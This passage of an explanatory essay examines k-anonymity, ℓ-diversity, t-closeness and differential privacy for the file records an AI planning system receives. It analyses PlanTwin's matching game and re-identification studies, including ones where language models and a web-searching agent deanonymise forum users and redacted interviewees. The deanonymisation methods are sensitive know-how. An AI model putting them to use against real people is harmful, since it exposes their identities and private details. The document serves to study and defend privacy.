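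Rameshwar responds with a weaker guarantee that still applies when datasets are combined. A dataset satisfies (ℓ,δ)-diversity if it is ℓ-diverse with probability at least 1 − δ. Here δ is a failure probability, unlike PlanTwin's δ. If t datasets each satisfy (ℓ,δ)-diversity, an adversary who combines them still finds at least ℓ possible values for every person, with probability at least 1 − tδ.

The method requires a central agency that knows how common each combination of personal details and disease is. The agency defines one set of groups for all the hospitals, so that at least ℓ diseases are reasonably common in each group. Each hospital then waits until it has enough records for all those diseases to appear. The lists from different hospitals will then have at least ℓ diseases in common. Suppose there are 100 groups, ℓ is 5, and each of the five diseases in a group accounts for at least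 0.1 per cent of all records. Each hospital then needs about 13,000 records to keep δ to 0.001. The probability that any of ten such releases fails is at most 1 per cent.

The proof assumes that the records are independent random draws from one known population, but a firm's files are not. An agent also can't wait for thousands more records before it asks for help. The result protects a private value, such as a disease, but doesn't limit the chance of matching a record to a person.

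One part of the method, using the same groups every time, would carry over to an AI agent. If the agent always sends the same fields in the same fixed categories, a second record of an unchanged file is identical to the first, and combining the two reveals nothing new about which file it is. PlanTwin's categories are fixed, but it releases fields as each task requires them, so two sessions may describe the same file with different fields. A firm could choose one short set of fields for all its sessions and services and count the classes on that set. The planner would then lack the extra fields that some tasks need.

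## How often do adversaries succeed in matching experiments?

In the main PlanTwin experiment, an adversary who could compare four fields picked the right file out of 15 in 94.1 per cent of attempts. This doesn't breach the 1/k bound, because most of the files were alone in their equivalence class. Tests on text about people have also found high success rates, for notes and chats cleaned by a filter and for pseudonymous accounts in a pool of about 89,000.

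### PlanTwin's matching game

Yu and colleagues ran the game on synthetic files drawn from a library of templates for code, configuration, documentation and infrastructure. In each of 500 trials, they drew a pool of 15 files and used five as targets. The adversary saw a target's record, knew the corresponding fields of every candidate, and chose the candidate that matched the target on the most fields.

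The weakest adversary guessed at random. Of the others, one compared only the kind, another compared the kind and semantic class (a role such as "payment service"), and the last compared those two plus the content tags and sensitivity level. A second run used 300 trials at each of six pool sizes from 5 to 30.

| Fields compared | 5 candidates | 15 candidates | 30 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 19.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
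| Kind | 63.1% | 33.5% | 19.7% |
| Kind and semantic class | 94.1% | 78.6% | 63.3% |
| All four tested fields | 98.9% | 94.1% | 88.3% |

A random guess among 30 files should be right 3.3 per cent of the time, so the measured 4.3 per cent gives some idea of the noise. The semantic class made the biggest difference. With 15 candidates it added 45 percentage points, and the tags and sensitivity level together added another 15.5.

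The adversary's mistakes were near misses. Yu and colleagues report a mean reciprocal rank of 0.973, a score that gives a target 1 point if the adversary ranks it first, 1/2 if second and 1/3 if third. When the first choice was wrong, the right file must almost always have come second. (With an accuracy of 94.1 per cent the score could be at most 0.9705, so the two figures probably treat ties slightly differently.)

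### Fifteen candidates, but classes of one

The graphs of these results are easy to misread because they define k differently from Theorem 1. They compare the adversary's accuracy with a line for 1/k, where k is the number of candidates, which one caption calls the "anonymity set size". In Theorem 1, k is the size of the target's equivalence class, which was far smaller than the number of candidates.

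The accuracies show how small the classes were. For a target drawn at random, average success is the number of classes divided by the number of files. If the adversary breaks ties at random, multiplying each accuracy by the pool size gives the average number of distinct records in the pool:

| Fields compared | Among 5 files | Among 15 files | Among 30 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 3.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
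| Kind and semantic class | 4.7 | 11.8 | 19.0 |
| All four tested fields | 4.9 | 14.1 | 26.5 |

PlanTwin has only six kinds, so the figure of 5.9 among 30 files is a useful check on the method. With all four fields, a typical pool of 15 files would have 13 with unique records and two that share a record. The adversary always identifies the 13 and has an even chance with each of the other two, so it matches 14 of the 15 on average, or 93 per cent. For the 13 unique files, k is 1 and the bound is 100 per cent.

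The adversary had no side information that favoured any member of a class over the others, so η was 1. The accuracy of 94.1 per cent came entirely from the way the fields split the pool. Putting k = 15 into Theorem 1 would wrongly imply that side information favoured one file over another by a factor of at least 223.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the size of the pool. If the template library had about 115 equally common patterns, accuracy would be 98, 94 and 88 per cent for the three pool sizes, close to the results measured with all four fields. With the same library, accuracy would fall to about 67 per cent with 100 files and 11.5 per cent with 1,000, because new files would mostly repeat existing records. Actual folders could behave quite differently, since a folder full of near-identical logs would have fewer patterns and one that covers many projects would keep producing new ones.

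### What the game left out

Neither version of the paper reports matching accuracy with the disclosure budget turned on. Yu and colleagues still conclude that the result validates the budget, and they attribute PlanTwin's privacy to its limits on what the planner sees. The experiment shows that full records need some protection, but it doesn't show that the budget provides enough.

The accuracies for fewer fields give a rough idea of what a budget could achieve. If the gatekeeper stopped after releasing the kind, an adversary facing the same 15 files would be right about a third of the time. If the gatekeeper also released the semantic class, the adversary would be right at least 78.6 per cent of the time, whatever other fields the gatekeeper withheld. A budget that allows the semantic class to be released would therefore do little to protect a small pool like this one.

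A real operator could succeed more often than the adversary in the game. The game didn't use freshness, size, usability tags, the confidence score or the links between objects. The adversary also saw only one record at a time, without the user's request or the results of earlier steps, and followed a simple matching rule, whereas an operator could use a language model.

Other features of the game favoured the adversary. It knew the tested fields of every candidate without error, whereas an operator working from a public copy or a guess about the firm's software would get some of them wrong. The target was always in the pool, which made the adversary a prosecutor in El Emam and Dankar's sense. No pool had more than 30 files. The 94.1 per cent figure best describes a well-informed adversary with a short list of varied files.

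### What the perfect privacy score measures

PlanTwin's headline privacy result is a score of 1.0 for *sensitive non-disclosure*, which is the share of planted sensitive items that never appear in what the planner receives:

sensitive non-disclosure = 1 − (planted items that reach the planner ÷ all planted items).

Yu and colleagues wrote 60 tasks and put three to eight sensitive items in each file, including email addresses, account names, access keys, hashed passwords and internal host names. None of these items reached any of the four cloud planners.

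The score counts leaked strings, but an adversary can match a record to a file without any. The record of vpn.conf would score 1.0 because it doesn't include the password, even though it fits only one file in the folder. Conversely, if one password leaked from a class of 1,000 identical records, the score would fall, but the operator might still be unable to tell which file it came from.

The score also stayed at 1.0 when Yu and colleagues switched off redaction or generalisation, although exact values make files easier to tell apart.

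PlanTwin's records can therefore hide every planted secret and still allow an adversary to identify 94.1 per cent of files.

### The conclusion in the journal version

Both versions say that the records are not intrinsically anonymous, but the journal version gives the point much more prominence. The preprint's abstract presents full non-disclosure of sensitive items without mentioning re-identification. The abstract of the journal version adds that files remain identifiable to a stronger adversary, and that controlling this risk is up to whoever deploys the system. Yu and colleagues recommend three measures, which they list "in order of empirical impact":

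1. Use the system where the adversary must consider many similar objects.
2. Prefer broad, common semantic classes, because a rare one can act almost as a name.
3. Restrict the list of content tags. A file tagged as containing a cryptographic key, a regulatory identifier and a development marker may be unique even if each tag is common.

PlanTwin enforces none of these.

The published accuracies don't support that order. Doubling the pool from 15 to 30 lowered accuracy by only 5.8 points, while ignoring the tags and sensitivity level lowered it by 15.5, and ignoring the semantic class as well lowered it by a further 45. A much larger pool might help more, but the data holder often can't choose its size, because if the operator has a listing of the folder, the pool is all the files in that folder.

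Broader semantic classes look like the most promising of the three, but nobody has tested how they affect matching or planning. One result suggests they could make plans worse. Yu and colleagues used a small language model instead of fixed rules to label files, and it sometimes gave different files nearly the same label, such as "structured record" for both a configuration file and a log. Plan quality fell by 10 to 15 percentage points with three of the four planners and rose by 1.4 points with the fourth. The labels were wrong as well as less distinctive, so a carefully chosen set of broad classes might do less harm.

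### Linking cleaned medical notes and chats

PlanTwin's records have a handful of fields with fixed values, but most of what people send to AI services is free text. Filters can clean this text but rarely reduce it to a form that many people share. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested how often an adversary who knows a few facts about someone can find that person's cleaned record.

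The records were patient descriptions from American medical licensing questions and real conversations between people and ChatGPT. A language model split each original record into single statements, such as a symptom or a habit. The adversary received three of these at random, reworded so that a search for the exact phrases would fail. A search program that compares meanings found the cleaned record closest to each statement, and the record chosen most often became the adversary's guess. The table shows how often this guess was correct.

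| Treatment of the text | Medical notes | Chats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 97% |
| Microsoft's Azure tool for removing personal information | 79% | 82% |
| Cleaning and paraphrasing by a language model | 70% | 74% |
| Finding personal details and making them vaguer | 55% | 82% |
| Three rounds in which a model infers personal attributes and rewrites the text to hide them | 54% | 65% |

Even the best of these treatments left more than half of the records open to a correct match. If every set of three facts had fitted at least two records equally well, the adversary could have been right at most half the time. So all the treatments left many records effectively in a class of one, even though some had removed nearly everything a filter would flag as personal.

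The adversary's success also depended on which facts it had. In the medical notes, the opening statements usually give the patient's age, sex and main complaint, while the last ones are more likely to cover details such as laboratory results. Without cleaning, the first three statements worked about as well as the last three. After the Azure tool had cleaned the notes, the adversary found the right one 62 per cent of the time from the first three statements and 82 per cent from the last three. With the three-round method, the figures were 39 and 64 per cent. The treatments had concentrated on details that people expect to be identifying and left others that worked just as well, such as laboratory results, which k-anonymity would class as quasi-identifiers but nobody had listed as such.

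A correct match is harmful mainly because it exposes the rest of the record. Xin and colleagues had a model compare the original notes with the records that the adversary found. By their measure, 74 per cent of the information was still available after the Azure tool had cleaned the notes, compared with 85 per cent without cleaning. The three facts alone revealed about 20 per cent.

Publishing synthetic notes instead of edited ones gave better protection, but only with differential privacy, which made the notes much less useful. Xin and colleagues trained a small model on the real notes and used it to write synthetic ones. Without differential privacy, 48 per cent of the original information was still recoverable. With ε set to 1,024, 10 per cent was. But a model using the synthetic notes answered only 42 per cent of the exam questions correctly, slightly fewer than the 44 per cent it managed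 with no notes. An ε of 1,024 also allows likelihood ratios of up to e^1024, so it gives practically no formal guarantee, and the protection was only against this particular attack.

These results probably overstate what a casual acquaintance could do. The adversary's facts came from the target's own record, so they were correct apart from the rewording, and the target was in the dataset. Exam questions are also written to contain telling details, which real notes may lack. But Xin and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound on leakage, since a better search method might find more.

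### Matching accounts among tens of thousands

The PlanTwin game had at most 30 candidates. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested language models on pools thousands of times as large.

In Lermen and colleagues' main test, the adversary tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 active accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers knew the correct matches because the owners had linked to LinkedIn from their forum profiles. The researchers removed those links, along with names and other direct identifiers. Language models then summarised what each account revealed, produced a shortlist for each profile, and either selected a match or returned none.

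Two measures describe the success of an adversary who may decline to answer. *Recall* is the share of targets matched correctly, and *precision* is the share of answers that are correct. When the system was tuned for 99 per cent precision, its recall was 45.1 per cent. An older method, which compared fixed attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages, had a recall of 0.1 per cent at the same precision.

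That result is worse for privacy than an average success rate of 45 per cent suggests, because the system could identify which matches were reliable, and for almost half of the people its answer was nearly certain. If every target had been in a class of two or three, an adversary who had to guess might also be right about 45 per cent of the time, but could never be confident about anyone. A guarantee of 1/k is meant to rule out near-certain matches for every individual.

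Larger candidate pools gave little protection. At 90 per cent precision, recall fell from 68 per cent with 1,000 candidates to 55 per cent with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 45 per cent for a million, but urge caution about such projections. PlanTwin's records have a limited number of possible values, so records must eventually repeat as the pool grows. Years of forum posts have no such limit, so a person's combination of jobs, places and interests can remain unique among a very large number of people.

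Adversaries also succeed more often when they have more text to work with. In another test, the adversary tried to match 9,781 Reddit users across film communities using only their opinions of films. At 90 per cent precision, recall was 3.1 per cent for users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 per cent for those who had mentioned ten or more. Each extra film works like another disclosed field. Overall recall was 8.5 per cent, because almost half of the users had only one film in common.

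### When the target may not be in the pool

In the LinkedIn test, every profile had a matching account. Often the adversary can't be sure of that, and then some confident answers will name an innocent stranger. Let π be the share of targets who have a match in the pool. Of those targets, let R be the share matched correctly and W the share matched wrongly. Let F be the share of the remaining targets for whom the adversary names someone anyway. Lermen and colleagues show that

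precision = πR ÷ (πR + πW + (1 − π)F).

Suppose R is 45 per cent, and W and F are both 0.5 per cent. If every target has a match, precision is 99 per cent. If only one target in 100 has a match, precision falls to 47 per cent, so more than half of the adversary's answers are wrong.

An adversary can restore precision by answering only in the clearest cases. Lermen and colleagues tested this with 10,000 candidates on Reddit users whose posts they had split into two periods at least a year apart. They calculated that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, the adversary could correctly match about 9 per cent of the targets who had one, at 90 per cent precision. Doubt about whether someone is in the data protects most people, but not those with the most distinctive posts.

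### Searching the open web

An operator doesn't need a prepared list of candidates to re-identify people. Lermen and colleagues also gave an AI agent a description of each of 338 Hacker News users, without names or direct identifiers, and let it search the web. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

In a harder test, the agent worked from interviews that Anthropic had published after partly redacting them for privacy. It named 11 of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and Lermen and colleagues judged nine of those names correct. They couldn't confirm this, because nobody had published the true identities.

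The success rates for forum users are probably too high for people who try to stay anonymous. Users in the LinkedIn and web-search tests had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so they may also have shared other details more freely. The split-profile tests matched two halves of a single account, which were naturally alike. The Reddit and Hacker News posts may also have been in the models' training data. However, more reasoning improved the results, which suggests that they weren't due to memorization alone.

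Lermen and colleagues argue that k-anonymity was designed for structured databases and doesn't account for attacks like theirs. This is a fair criticism of applying k-anonymity to free text, where nobody can list all the quasi-identifiers in advance. But their tests didn't enforce a minimum class size on any of the texts, so the results don't show that the 1/k bound fails when its assumptions hold. Even a much better model can't tell apart objects with identical records unless it has side information.

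## What can a recipient still learn when the bound holds?

The 1/k bound limits only the chance that a recipient matches a record to the right object. The rest of this section assumes that the data holder has counted the objects, that every class has at least k members, and that the recipient knows nothing that favours one member over another. Even then, the recipient can learn a secret that all members of a class share. Someone who knows how the software works may also recover details it was meant to hide.

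### When everyone in the class has the same secret

*ℓ-Diversity* (Machanavajjhala et al., 2007) describes a hospital that publishes the records of twelve patients in three classes of four. Alice has seen an ambulance take away her neighbour Bob, who is 31 and lives in ZIP code 13053. He must be one of the four patients in their thirties whose ZIP codes begin with 130. Alice has a one in four chance of picking out his row, the most that 4-anonymity allows. But all four patients have cancer, so she learns his diagnosis without knowing which row is his.

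This is *attribute disclosure*, which means learning something new about a person, with or without finding that person's record. It can happen by chance. Machanavajjhala and colleagues consider 60,000 patients in groups of five, with three equally common diagnoses unrelated to age or address. The chance that all five members of a group share a diagnosis is 3 × (1/3)^5, or 1 in 81, so about 740 people would be exposed. With groups of ten, the expected number of groups whose members all share a diagnosis would be less than one. But a larger k helps much less if one diagnosis is very common, or if it is correlated with the details that define the group, as cancer was with age in Bob's class.

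### Two replies: ℓ-diversity and t-closeness

The hospital can protect Bob better without enlarging his class. Eight of its patients are under 40, four in ZIP code 13053 and four in 13068. The original release grouped these eight by age. Grouping them by ZIP code gives Bob different companions:

| How the hospital groups the eight | Diagnoses in Bob's class | Chance that Bob has cancer | Distance from the whole table |
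|---|---|---|---|
| By age | cancer, cancer, cancer, cancer | 100% | 0.58 |
| By ZIP code | heart disease, viral infection, cancer, cancer | 50% | 0.08 |

ℓ-diversity has several definitions, which measure the mix of sensitive values differently. Bob's new class is 3-diverse under the definition that counts different values. It is only 2-diverse under a second definition, which allows no more than 1/ℓ of the members to share a value, because half of its members have cancer. The second definition is more useful, since it limits the recipient's confidence in any one diagnosis to 1/ℓ. A third definition uses entropy, which measures how even the mix is, and gives the class a score of about 2.8.

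The last column of the table relates to t-closeness (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007), which requires the mix of values in each class to be within a distance t of the mix in the whole table. Of the twelve patients, five have cancer, four have a viral infection and three have heart disease. If all diseases count as equally different, the distance is the share of a class whose diagnoses would have to change to match the table's mix. The distance is 7/12 for Bob's original class and 1/12 for his new one.

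Li and colleagues designed t-closeness to fix two weaknesses in ℓ-diversity, the first of which appears when a sensitive value is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of the people in a dataset have tested positive for a virus. A class with equal numbers of positive and negative results has the highest possible diversity for two values, but it raises each member's apparent chance of infection from 1 to 50 per cent. A class with 49 positive results and one negative has the same diversity score as one with 49 negative and one positive, although the first is far more damaging. Under t-closeness with t = 0.05, no class could be more than 6 per cent positive.

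The second weakness is that different values can mean nearly the same thing. A class whose members have a gastric ulcer, gastritis or stomach cancer is 3-diverse, but anyone who can place Bob in it learns that he has a stomach disease. t-closeness can use a distance measure that accounts for how similar the values are. In a table with salaries up to 11,000, a class with salaries of 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 is then further from the table's overall distribution than a class with salaries spread over the whole range.

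ℓ-diversity can also be expensive where it isn't needed. Few people mind others knowing that they tested negative, but every 2-diverse class must contain someone who tested positive. There are only 100 such people, so the whole table can have at most 100 classes.

t-closeness has a cost of its own. It weakens the connection between personal details and sensitive values, which is often what researchers want to study. It also treats the overall mix as public. Li and colleagues argue that any useful release discloses this mix, and they limit only what a recipient learns beyond it. If all twelve patients had cancer, every class would match the table perfectly, and Alice would still learn Bob's diagnosis.

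Both replies are designed for tables where some columns help identify a person and another holds the secret. In a PlanTwin record, every disclosed field helps define the class, so members of a class match in all of them. To check for attribute disclosure, the firm should group the files by what the operator already knows. In the folder of ten files, an operator with a listing knows each file's kind and age. Files of the same kind and age have the same contents label, so the operator learns the label for all ten files, including the nine that share their record with at least one other file.

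Withholding the kind would help a little. Three of the seven recent records would mention personal data, and one of the three old records would mention a password. But the operator would still guess that redundancies.docx is more likely than login.py to contain personal data.

### Working backwards from the software's choices

Good anonymisation software hides as little as it can, to keep the data useful. A recipient who knows this can ask why the software hid a particular detail.

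The firm with ten files could reach k = 3 by shortening the records of its three old files to "old". If all three had the same contents label, the firm could have kept that label and still had a class of three. An operator who knows that the firm sends as much detail as k = 3 allows can therefore conclude that the labels differ. At least one of the old files must contain something sensitive, even though none of their records includes a contents label.

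*Transparent Anonymization* (Xiao, Tao and Koudas, 2010) gives an example in which the same reasoning reveals a diagnosis. A hospital publishes patient records in groups where at most half the patients have the same disease, and its software splits a group whenever both parts would satisfy that rule. One published group contains Cate and Don, who are both 32 and share a ZIP code, and four older patients. Two of the six have gastritis, and the others each have a different disease, so Cate appears to have a one in three chance of having gastritis.

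The adversary knows everyone's age and ZIP code from a voter list, and sees that the software could have put Cate and Don in a group of their own. It didn't, so one of the two smaller groups would have broken the rule. The four older patients would have broken it only if three of them had the same disease, and no disease appears more than twice. Cate and Don must therefore have the same disease, which must be gastritis because no other disease appears twice.

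This argument fails when the table hides more than necessary, but others may still work. Xiao and colleagues describe a contrived program that publishes a certain coarse table only when the original data takes one particular form. The table hides more than it needs to, but anyone who knows the program can work out every patient's disease from it.

Xiao and colleagues' solution, *transparent ℓ-diversity*, assumes that the adversary knows the software, its settings and everyone's quasi-identifiers, but not the sensitive values. The adversary's confidence in any sensitive value must stay at or below 1/ℓ, even after the adversary considers which original tables would have led the software to publish this one. Xiao and colleagues give three algorithms that meet this requirement, with running times that grow only slightly faster than the square of the number of records. Most earlier algorithms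 designed for such an adversary took exponential time.

Cohen showed in 2022 that an adversary can sometimes recover the generalised details themselves, an attack Cohen calls *downcoding*. Transparent ℓ-diversity doesn't try to protect these details. In one example, 100 people fall into ten clusters, with k = 10 and many numerical attributes. About nine people in ten are close to the centre of their cluster on every attribute, while the rest are widely scattered. For each attribute, the software can publish either a narrow range around the centre or a wide one.

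Suppose a cluster has exactly ten people, one of them an outlier. All ten published records must be identical, so the software publishes a narrow range for an attribute if the outlier falls inside it and a wide range if not. When the adversary sees a wide range, the outlier must be outside the narrow range and the other nine people must be inside it. Over many attributes, the wide and narrow ranges give the outlier a pattern that almost nobody else would have.

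Cohen proves that, for some kinds of data, this type of attack works against every program that generalises data by a fixed hierarchy and no more than necessary. It works even if the data holder treats every attribute as a quasi-identifier, and even against ℓ-diversity and t-closeness. On clustered data like that in the example, the adversary can narrow down at least three eighths of the attributes in a fixed share of the records. On more contrived data, the adversary can narrow down every attribute of every record with probability close to 1.

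The attack needs no facts about particular people, but the adversary must know the general distribution of the data. The theorems show that k-anonymity's protection depends on that distribution, even when the data holder has listed every quasi-identifier. They don't show that most k-anonymous tables are open to this attack, because Cohen did not test it on existing anonymisation software and knew of no package that guarantees minimal generalisation.

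PlanTwin's fixed categories are an advantage here. Whether a file counts as "recent" depends only on that file, so the category reveals nothing about the others. A firm that counts its classes and then adjusts the categories loses some of this advantage, unless it keeps one coarse set of fields even when the count would allow more detail.

### A description that fits exactly one person

European data protection law mentions *singling out*, which doesn't require a name, as one way of identifying someone. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2020) turns this idea into a mathematical test. An adversary sees a release and writes a description, which *isolates* a person if exactly one row of the original data fits it.

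Isolation alone doesn't show that the release was at fault, because an adversary can often achieve it by guessing. In a dataset of 365 random people, the description "born on 15 March" fits exactly one of them about 37 per cent of the time. In general, if a description fits a random person with probability w, and the dataset has n people, the chance of isolating someone without seeing the release is

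n × w × (1 − w)^(n − 1).

This baseline probability is highest when w is 1/n and close to zero for much more specific descriptions. Cohen and Nissim therefore say that an adversary *predicate singles out* a person by producing a very specific description that isolates someone far more often than the baseline. A method is secure if no adversary can do this from its output.

A k-anonymous table can fail this test because the description of a class may already be very specific. Suppose a hospital with 10,000 patients publishes a class of five whose shared details would fit only one person in ten million. The release gives birth years but not dates. The adversary adds an arbitrary condition that one person in five meets, such as "born after 19 October". The chance that exactly one of the five patients meets this condition is (4/5)^4, or 41 per cent. The class description and the added condition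 together fit one person in 50 million, so without the release, the chance that they match exactly one patient would be only 0.02 per cent.

Cohen and Nissim prove that this attack works in general if the data is varied enough and the classes are not too large. Its success rate is about 37 per cent multiplied by the probability that the class description is very specific. An attacker can isolate a person almost every time if the software describes each class by the exact range of its members' values, because both ends of the range are real values and the attacker can base a description on one of them. The attacks also work against ℓ-diversity and t-closeness.

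Coarse categories fixed in advance carry much less risk. If 1,000 files fall into 54 equally common classes, a typical class has 18 or 19 members. An adversary who adds a condition that one member in 18 or 19 meets will isolate a file about 38 per cent of the time. But the full description fits about one file in 1,000, and a description that specific would isolate a file 37 per cent of the time without the release, so the release gives the adversary almost no advantage. The risk comes from class descriptions that are far more specific than expected for a class of that size. Software that fits its categories closely to the data typically produces such descriptions.

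These results conflict with a 2014 opinion from the Article 29 Working Party, the European data protection advisory body since replaced by the EDPB. The Working Party named three risks that anonymisation must address: singling out, linking records and inferring attributes. It concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out but was less certain about differential privacy. Cohen and Nissim reach the opposite conclusion on both. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues still used the three risks as legal benchmarks in April 2026.

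The disagreement is partly about what singling out means. The Working Party defined it as isolating records that identify an individual in the dataset. Nobody can isolate a row of a k-anonymous table by its quasi-identifiers alone, because at least k rows share them. Cohen and Nissim instead apply the adversary's description to the original data, where the rows differ. They accept that other formal definitions are possible, but argue that the Working Party gave no mathematical analysis and that regulators shouldn't define privacy as whatever a favoured technique provides.

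A defender of the Working Party could reply that adding a random birthday condition hardly identifies anyone, because the adversary has no name and can't tell whether the description fits one person, several or none. This is a reasonable objection to the simplest attack, but Cohen's later work largely answers it. The pattern found by downcoding describes a particular outlier, and on suitable data the adversary can produce many such descriptions and be nearly certain that each fits exactly one person. The adversary still has no name, although a precise description makes it easier to find one later.

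The EDPB's record isolation test leaves room for both views, since a unique combination of values only prompts further analysis.

### What the whole collection reveals

An AI planner receives many records at once, along with the links between them, and together these can reveal what an organisation does even if every file is in a large class. Suppose a planner receives 300 identical records of restricted patient files, 40 of appointment logs and a dozen of billing modules that depend on both. Its operator has at most a 1 in 300 chance of matching a patient record to the right file, but can be fairly sure that the customer runs a clinic.

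A larger k doesn't protect against this. If the clinic had 3,000 patient files, each would be harder to identify, but the nature of the business would be even clearer. Links can also reveal information without splitting a class. If every billing module depends on the same kind of database, the link reveals part of the clinic's software, even though it doesn't distinguish one module from another.

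Yu and colleagues use the term *structural inference* for what an operator can infer from the links and from the operations that the planner needs. Unusual dependencies and rarely used operations are especially revealing. PlanTwin restricts links to a few types, such as "depends on" or "conflicts with". Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this only reduces the leak, because the planner needs the same structure to produce a good plan. They did not test how much a planner could infer.

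ℓ-diversity and t-closeness offer little help. t-closeness treats the overall mix as public, and in the clinic's case the overall mix is what gives it away. A firm that wants to hide its line of business has to replace revealing labels with broader ones, such as "structured record" for "patient file", or keep that part of the work on its own machines.

### How differential privacy differs

The guarantees covered so far limit what a recipient can infer from particular records or classes, whereas differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect what the data holder publishes.

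| Guarantee | What it limits | Whom it protects | What the recipient may know |
|---|---|---|---|
| (k,δ)-anonymity | the chance of matching a record to its object | every object in a class of at least k | anything that favours one member over another by a factor of at most η |
| ℓ-diversity | confidence in a sensitive value | everyone in the table | people's quasi-identifiers; also the software, in the transparent version |
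| t-closeness | how far the mix in a class departs from the overall mix | everyone in the table | people's quasi-identifiers and the overall mix |
| Differential privacy | how much one record can change the probability of any output | everyone whose record is in the data | anything, including the method and every other record |

The last entry is the main advantage of differential privacy. It doesn't depend on a list of quasi-identifiers or an estimate of η, because differential privacy limits the effect of a record rather than the recipient's final belief. An adversary who starts out nearly certain of something will remain so after the release.

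Cohen and Nissim prove that differential privacy also prevents predicate singling out. A very specific description that isolates a row matches a much larger share of the dataset than of the population, and an adversary can't reliably obtain such a description from an output that barely depends on any one row. The adversary's chance of success is at most n × (e^ε × w + δ), with δ here in the differential-privacy sense. For the hospital with 10,000 patients (n) and a description that fits one person in 50 million (w), an ε of 1 limits that chance to about 0.05 per cent if δ is small enough to ignore, compared with 41 per cent for the k-anonymous table.

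Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about the group. If a noisy count shows that nearly all of a firm's configuration files contain passwords, an operator can conclude that vpn.conf probably does too. The operator would reach the same conclusion if vpn.conf had been left out of the count. Most structural inference works this way, so protecting each file separately would not prevent it.

### Why noise doesn't suit a record that someone must act on

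Adding noise works well for totals because a small error makes little difference to a large count. If a firm has 1,000 files and ten contain a password, software on the firm's machine could count the files with passwords, add noise with ε = 1 and report the result. That figure would typically be wrong by about one.

A planner that schedules password changes has to identify the ten files that contain passwords. Suppose the software protects each file's yes/no password label separately by sometimes reversing it at random. With ε = 1, it can report the true label with a probability of at most e/(e + 1), or 73 per cent. At that probability, it would on average flag about seven of the ten files that contain a password and 266 of the 990 that don't, so 97 per cent of the flags would be wrong.

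Less noise means much weaker protection. To report the true label 99 per cent of the time, ε must be about 4.6, which allows a likelihood ratio of 99. About half of the flags would still be wrong, because files without passwords are much more common than files with them. Reporting ten fields with the same accuracy would bring the total ε to 46.

More careful design wouldn't remove the conflict, because differential privacy requires the output to stay nearly the same when one record changes, while a useful instruction about one file must depend on what that file is. Cohen notes that data holders who switch to differential privacy must give up the one-to-one correspondence between published and real records. Yu and colleagues say differential privacy is difficult to apply to prompts, because text is high-dimensional and small changes can alter its meaning. They consider it better suited to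 training models and to aggregate statistics.

### The case for k-anonymity

The best argument for k-anonymity in this setting is that generalised records remain true, so a planner can act on the right file without access to its name or contents. Generalisation also seems to reduce quality only slightly. Three of the four planners that Yu and colleagues tested scored between 0.79 and 0.81 with PlanTwin's records, compared with 0.80 to 0.84 with the raw data. The fourth, Gemini 3 Flash, fell from 0.83 to 0.69. None of these tests enforced a minimum class size, so quality could fall further under a real guarantee.

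The European legal test also supports the case for these bounds, because it covers only means reasonably likely to be used. Many of the attacks above depend on conditions that a data holder can check or avoid. The data holder can count how many different sensitive values occur among the files that an operator could confuse with one another. It can also fix coarse categories in advance, which removes most of the advantage that downcoding and singling out rely on.

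Critics such as Cohen argue that k-anonymity keeps failing in ways its users didn't foresee, so any list of precautions will always be incomplete. This is a strong argument against publishing a detailed table for anyone to download. It is less convincing when a firm sends a few coarse records to one company, because the likely alternatives are sending the files themselves or using a weaker local model. The operator will still learn whatever the released fields and links reveal.

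This defence covers only tasks in which the service must act on particular objects. A firm that wants advice on how many of its files are out of date can count them on its own machine, add noise and send the total instead of the records.
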